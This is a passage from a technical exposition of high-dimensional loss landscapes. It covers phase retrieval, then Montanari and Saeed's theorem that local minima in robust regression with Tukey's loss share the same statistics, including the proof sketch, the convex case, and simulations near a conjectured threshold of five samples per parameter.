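Wider students also tend to have a discontinuous BBP transition, in which the overlap between the lowest eigenvector and the teacher jumps at the threshold. The density of eigenvalues then vanishes exponentially fast at the edge of the bulk. With so few eigenvalues near the edge, a finite matrix can have an informative eigenvector well below the theoretical threshold. Annesi and colleagues expect this effect to offset the exceptions in practice, since it grows with p.

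These results describe the Hessian before training. In infinite dimension, an informative start did not help a one-neuron student between α = 1.13 and 6.55. For wider students, Annesi and colleagues report only preliminary simulations of training. In finite dimension, an earlier and stronger descent direction should help, for the same reason that ordinary random starts succeed earlier than the infinite-dimensional theory predicts.

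### Is trivialisation necessary or sufficient?

Gradient descent can succeed even when bad minima exist. In phase retrieval, the clearest evidence comes from runs with different starting points on the same loss. For a = 1 and α = 3, runs held on the equator and then released usually get stuck, so bad minima exist there. Runs that start from the lowest eigenvector of the Hessian reach the signal at the same α. In the spiked matrix-tensor model, even random starts can succeed despite exponentially many bad minima.

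For random starts in phase retrieval, comparing 4.0 with 7.49 overstates the evidence that descent succeeds while bad minima remain. Most of the gap between these values reflects the looseness of the upper bound, because above 4.39 the dominant points in the count are saddles. The interval in which descent succeeds while the lowest-loss minima remain stable is only about 4.0 to 4.39. This is about as wide as the disagreement between theory and simulation for a = 1, so these figures cannot establish that the interval exists.

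On a benign landscape, gradient descent with small enough steps reaches a global minimum from almost every start, though not necessarily quickly. A negative $\tilde\Sigma_0$ at every overlap $q$ below 1 would exclude bad minima at any fixed distance from the signal. But the numerical solution becomes unreliable as $q$ approaches 1, so the calculated map does not cover the region closest to the signal.

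According to earlier work that Bonnaire and colleagues cite, approximate message passing can recover the signal below both thresholds, for α above 1.13. This iterative algorithm does not simply descend the loss.

Whether gradient descent succeeds from a random start depends on whether the states where it would otherwise stop have a descent direction. Maillard and colleagues assume that these states are the most numerous minima, which would follow if the size of a minimum's basin of attraction did not depend on the minimum's loss. Their simulations on the equator support the assumption, but nobody yet knows how to calculate the basin sizes and test it directly.

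## Robust regression: a theorem that all minima look alike

The thresholds for phase retrieval come from calculations that are not yet fully rigorous. Montanari and Saeed, however, proved a theorem for linear regression with a loss that limits the influence of outliers. If the sample ratio α exceeds a constant and a small system of equations has only one solution, then all local minima in a ball around the signal have nearly the same training loss and lie at nearly the same distance from the signal.

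### A loss that levels off

The labels are $y_i=\theta^*\cdot x_i+w_i$ with noise $w_i$, and θ can be any vector. The empirical risk is the average of $\ell(\theta\cdot x_i-y_i)$. The main example of ℓ is Tukey's loss, which levels off at a cutoff κ:

$$\ell(t)=\frac{\kappa^2}6\left[1-\Big(1-\frac{t^2}{\kappa^2}\Big)^3\right]\ \text{for } |t|\le\kappa,\qquad \ell(t)=\frac{\kappa^2}6\ \text{for } |t|>\kappa.$$

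Up to the cutoff κ, the loss has curvature $\ell''(t)=(1-t^2/\kappa^2)(1-5t^2/\kappa^2)$. This equals 1 at zero, becomes negative at an error of 0.45κ and reaches its lowest value, −0.8, at 0.77κ. Samples with errors between 0.45κ and κ therefore contribute negative curvature to the Hessian, and samples with larger errors contribute nothing.

With unlimited data, the risk depends only on the distance $r=|\theta-\theta^*|$. The prediction error $(\theta-\theta^*)\cdot x$ on a new standard Gaussian input has the same distribution as rG, where G is a standard normal variable. The population risk is therefore $F(r)=\mathbb E[\ell(rG-w)]$, and integration by parts gives its slope:

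$$F'(r)=r\,\mathbb E[\ell''(rG-w)].$$

If the mean curvature on the right is positive at every distance, θ* is the only stationary point of the population risk.

### What the theorem says

The theorem assumes Gaussian inputs, independent noise with finite variance and a fixed ratio α = n/d in the limit. The first three derivatives of the loss must be Lipschitz, so the curvature ℓ″ is bounded. Let L be its largest absolute value, which is 1 for Tukey's loss. The theorem covers local minima within a distance A of θ* at which the mean of ℓ′² over the samples exceeds a². (A further technical condition excludes nearly degenerate points.) Suppose that, for every r between a/(2L) and A,

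$$\alpha>\frac{9L^2}{\mathbb E[\ell''(rG-w)]^2}\,\log\frac{4e\,r^2L^2\alpha^2}{a^2}.$$

Then, with high probability, the statistics of every such minimum are close to a solution of the system of equations below. If the system has a single solution, rate trivialisation holds in this region.

The dimension does not appear in the condition, so a sample size proportional to d is enough. Mei and colleagues need an extra factor of log d to match the stationary points one by one.

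For Tukey's loss, the condition on ℓ′² holds inside the ball when α is large enough and the noise has a nonzero probability of lying strictly between 0 and κ in absolute value. These two assumptions ensure that, at every θ in the ball, a fixed fraction of the samples has an error at which the loss has an appreciable slope.

Tukey's loss does not quite satisfy the smoothness assumption, because its third derivative jumps from 8/κ to zero at the cutoff. Montanari and Saeed do not address this in their proof for this loss, but smoothing the loss slightly at the cutoff would presumably fix it.

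### The system of equations

The system has two unknowns, the distance r and a positive number s. It describes the prediction error v on a training sample through the proximal operator:

$$v=\arg\min_x\Big\{\frac{(x-rG)^2}{2s}+\ell(x-w)\Big\},\qquad\text{so}\qquad v+s\,\ell'(v-w)=rG.$$

We can interpret rG as the error that a model trained without this sample makes on it. Including the sample pulls the prediction towards its label by an amount proportional to the slope of the loss. With a non-convex loss, the minimisation could have several solutions, but the function in braces is strictly convex if s is below $1/L_{\min}$, where $-L_{\min}$ is the lowest curvature of the loss. For Tukey's loss, this means s < 1.25.

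Three conditions determine r and s, with ℓ′ and ℓ″ evaluated at v − w:

- The Stieltjes condition $\alpha\,\mathbb E\big[s\ell''/(1+s\ell'')\big]=1$ is the bulk equation of the Hessian at zero.
- Stationarity requires $\mathbb E[v\,\ell']=0$, because the gradient has no component along θ − θ*. Given the Stieltjes condition, this is equivalent to $r^2=\alpha s^2\,\mathbb E[\ell'^2]$.
- The stability inequality $\alpha\,\mathbb E\big[(s\ell''/(1+s\ell''))^2\big]<1$ ensures that s belongs to a Hessian whose bulk is non-negative.

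(The theorem as printed leaves the noise out of the proximal step, and its stationarity condition then has no solution with r > 0 for Tukey's loss. The appendix derives the form given here. In another display, the stability inequality contains the proximal operator where its derivative, 1/(1 + sℓ″), should stand.)

For least squares, ℓ″ = 1 and the Stieltjes condition gives s = 1/(α − 1). After the proximal step, ℓ′ equals (rG − w)/(1 + s), and with noise variance σ² the stationarity condition becomes r² = (r² + σ²)/α. The solution is r² = σ²/(α − 1), which is the familiar error of least squares.

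### From a non-negative Hessian to a bound

The proof bounds the expected number of local minima at distance r whose pairs (v, w) have distribution ν. Let $\mu_r$ be the distribution that these pairs would have if θ did not depend on the data. Up to factors that are negligible on the exponential scale, the expected number is at most $e^{-n\Phi}$, with the rate function

$$\Phi(r,\nu)=\sup_s\Big\{H(\nu|\mu_r)-\mathbb E_\nu\log(1+s\ell'')+\frac1{2\alpha}\log\frac{e\,\alpha s^2\,\mathbb E_\nu[\ell'^2]}{r^2}\Big\}.$$

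(The paper's general theorem omits the minus sign in front of Φ, but the proof has it. The full rate function also includes a non-negative term for the distribution of the coordinates of θ.)

The supremum over s comes from the Hessian. When the bulk of its spectrum is non-negative, the logarithm of its determinant equals a minimum over the values of s that satisfy the stability inequality. This logarithm appears in Φ with a minus sign, so the minimum becomes a supremum. Every admissible s therefore gives a lower bound on Φ, and the proof can use whichever is most convenient.

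Close to θ*, one choice of s settles the matter. Let $\pi_s$ be the distribution of (v, w) that the proximal step produces. When stationarity holds, the expression in braces equals

$$H(\nu|\pi_s)+\frac1{2\alpha}\big(\log x-x+1\big),\qquad x=\frac{\alpha s^2\,\mathbb E_\nu[\ell'^2]}{r^2}.$$

The second term is never positive, and it vanishes at x = 1. Setting $s=r/\sqrt{\alpha\,\mathbb E_\nu[\ell'^2]}$ gives x = 1 and Φ ≥ H(ν|π_s) ≥ 0. Equality requires ν = $\pi_s$, and integrating by parts then recovers the Stieltjes condition. This s is admissible if r is at most $\sqrt{\mathbb E_\nu[\ell'^2]}/(2L)$, because for α > 1 every s below $1/(2L\sqrt\alpha)$ satisfies the stability inequality for every ν.

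Farther out, the proof relies on the slope of the population risk. Stationarity requires $\mathbb E_\nu[v\ell']=0$, but under $\mu_r$ this average is $r^2\,\mathbb E[\ell''(rG-w)]$. The data would have to be unusual enough to cancel it. Talagrand's transport inequality, which limits how far a distribution can be from a Gaussian with a given relative entropy, turns this into

$$H(\nu|\mu_r)\ \ge\ \frac{\mathbb E[\ell''(rG-w)]^2}{18L^2}.$$

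With s = 1/(2Lα), the other terms lower Φ by at most $\frac1{2\alpha}\log(4er^2L^2\alpha^2/a^2)$. The theorem's condition is exactly that the entropy is larger than this amount.

The probability of cancelling the population slope is about $e^{-cn}$. The log d disappears because the number of places where this could happen contributes a factor of only about $e^{d\log\alpha}$, up to constants in the exponent, whereas the grid in the uniform convergence argument had about $e^{c\,d\log d}$ points.

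Unlike the phase retrieval count of Maillard and colleagues, the proof requires no condition on the signal direction, because the population risk has a nonzero gradient everywhere except at θ*.

### The convex case

Asgari and colleagues had already obtained rate trivialisation for convex losses in 2025, without a large constant. If ℓ″ is never negative, every positive s is admissible, so the argument for points close to θ* works at all distances. The stability inequality also follows from the Stieltjes condition, because sℓ″/(1 + sℓ″) lies between 0 and 1, so its square is smaller than itself. For a non-convex loss, the inequality is a separate requirement and can fail.

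A strictly convex loss has at most one minimum, so the result was partly a test of the method. The count is only an upper bound on the number of minima, and a loose bound could have failed to rule out minima with the wrong statistics.

Asgari and colleagues also proved when the system has a unique solution, by showing that its solutions minimise a convex function. For regression without a penalty, the problem is

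$$\min_{r\ge0}\ \min_{\mathbb E[u^2]\le r^2/\alpha}\ \mathbb E\big[\ell(rG+u-w)\big].$$

Here u is how far training can shift the prediction on a sample towards its label. Without u, the expression would be the population risk. For least squares, the best u shrinks the residual by r/√α, so the inner minimum is $\frac12\big(\sqrt{r^2+\sigma^2}-r/\sqrt\alpha\big)^2$. Minimising it over r gives r² = σ²/(α − 1) again, and the mean squared training residual is σ²(1 − 1/α).

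The main application was multinomial regression, which assigns each input to one of several classes. If the system has a solution, the fit exists with high probability and its statistics converge to that solution. If the system has no solution, the probability that a fit of bounded size exists tends to zero. Earlier proofs for several classes needed a uniform positive lower bound on the curvature of the loss, which the multinomial loss lacks.

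In the three-class simulations, the predicted training and test errors closely matched the measured ones. On the photographs of clothing, the training loss was lower than predicted and the test loss higher, but the model misclassified fewer test images than predicted.

### Why older methods do not settle the non-convex case

Gordon's min-max inequality compares the lowest training loss with the minimum of a simpler random function. For convex losses, the comparison works in both directions and gives the exact limit. For non-convex losses, it gives only a lower bound, which is usually not tight. Even an exact value for the lowest loss would not rule out local minima with higher loss.

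Approximate message passing is an iterative algorithm that a deterministic recursion tracks exactly for any fixed number of steps. The recursion can describe the minimum that the algorithm converges to, but describing every minimum would require an algorithm that provably converges to each of them. A third technique examines how the minimiser changes when one sample is left out, but without convexity the minimiser could move to a different valley.

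In 2025, Vilucchio and co-authors proved, under technical conditions, that the same equations describe the global minimum for non-convex losses of this kind. According to Montanari and Saeed, their proof combines the first two methods. The count also shows that, at large α, no local minimum in the region has different statistics.

### A conjectured threshold at five samples per parameter

In their numerical example, Montanari and Saeed use a signal of length one, a cutoff of κ = 1 and noise with four possible values:

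| Noise value | −10A | −A | A | 10A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1% | 49% | 49% | 1% |

The signal-to-noise ratio is |θ*|² divided by the noise variance, which is 2.98A². Most of the paper's plots use a ratio of about 2.73, so A is about 0.35 and the outliers are at ±3.5, far beyond the cutoff.

They solved the system by iteration and found a stable solution only above a threshold $\alpha_{\rm tr}$ that depends on the signal-to-noise ratio. They chose a signal-to-noise ratio of 2.73 because it gives a threshold of about 5. As α falls towards 5, the left-hand side of the stability inequality rises to 1, which means the lower edge of the Hessian's bulk falls to zero. Near the same value of α, the computed rate function stops being convex around its minimum. They conjecture that the landscape becomes trivial exactly at $\alpha_{\rm tr}$.

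Simulated Hessians support this. Across 50 datasets of 10,000 samples each, the smallest eigenvalue at the point where gradient descent stopped came very close to zero as α approached 5, as predicted. The theory does not rule out a few eigenvalues below the bulk, though Montanari and Saeed expect none above the threshold.

The most direct test runs gradient descent repeatedly on the same data, starting from 30 random points on the unit sphere for each of 30 datasets with d = 200. For each dataset, it measures the largest distance between any two end points and the number of clusters they form. Runs on the same dataset ended at the same point above the conjectured threshold and at very different points below it. This change followed the predicted curve as α and the signal-to-noise ratio varied. In single datasets with d = 1,000, the end points moved closer together as α increased from 2.5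 to 5.

Montanari and Saeed also compared the predicted distance to θ* and training loss with averages over 100 datasets at d = 500. Above the threshold, the predictions come from the system of equations and agree closely with the averages. Below the threshold, the predictions come from the rate function, and Montanari and Saeed present them only as approximations. The expected number of minima is exponentially large there, and rare datasets dominate this expectation.

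A minimum can be predictable without being accurate. For large α, the system gives a squared error of about 0.65/α for this noise, compared with 0.37/α for ordinary least squares. The cutoff is so low that even typical noise of ±0.35 falls where the loss has little curvature. With κ = 2, the error would fall to about 0.16/α.

### How far the proof is from the threshold

The constant in the theorem is much larger than 5. In this example the mean curvature near θ* is about 0.33, so the condition requires α to exceed about 1,250 for any choice of region. Even for least squares, which has a single minimum for every α > 1, the condition requires α > 90.

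The condition is stricter for a larger region, because the mean curvature falls roughly like 0.06/r³ at large distances. A random point on the unit sphere is about √2 away from θ*, where the mean curvature is 0.018. For a ball that contains the starting points of the simulations, the condition requires roughly a million samples per parameter. By comparison, log d is only about 14 when d is a million. The theorem improves the order of the required sample size, but it does not explain the behaviour at α = 5 to 10, where the evidence is numerical.

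### Minima far from the signal

Other minima can exist outside the ball. Even for large α, the computed rate function becomes negative at large distances, so the bound allows exponentially many minima there on average.

One-dimensional regression with noise ±0.35 and cutoff 1 shows how local minima far from $\theta^*$ arise. Let $x_1$ be the input closest to zero and $w_1$ the noise in its sample. The point $\theta^*+w_1/x_1$ fits that sample exactly, but its error exceeds the cutoff on every input at least 3.9 times as far from zero as $x_1$. In about a quarter of large datasets, all the other inputs are that far from zero, so the point is a strict local minimum. Its distance from $\theta^*$ grows in proportion to the sample size $n$, and its loss is almost the maximum.

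Such minima cannot be global when α is large. With unlimited data, the loss in the four-valued example is 0.056 at θ* and approaches 0.167 far away. Tukey's loss is bounded, and the samples with an error above a given level always lie in two half-spaces, so standard bounds keep the difference between the two risks to order 1/√α over the whole space. For large enough α, the global minimum must therefore lie in the ball. Gradient descent that never increases the loss cannot leave the ball if the loss is higher on the boundary than at the starting point.

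### One minimum or many?

Rate trivialisation would still allow several minima with the same statistics inside the ball. The repeated descents above the threshold support Montanari and Saeed's unproved expectation that there is only one. But those runs show only the minima that descent reaches from starting points on the unit sphere, where about half the samples are within the cutoff.
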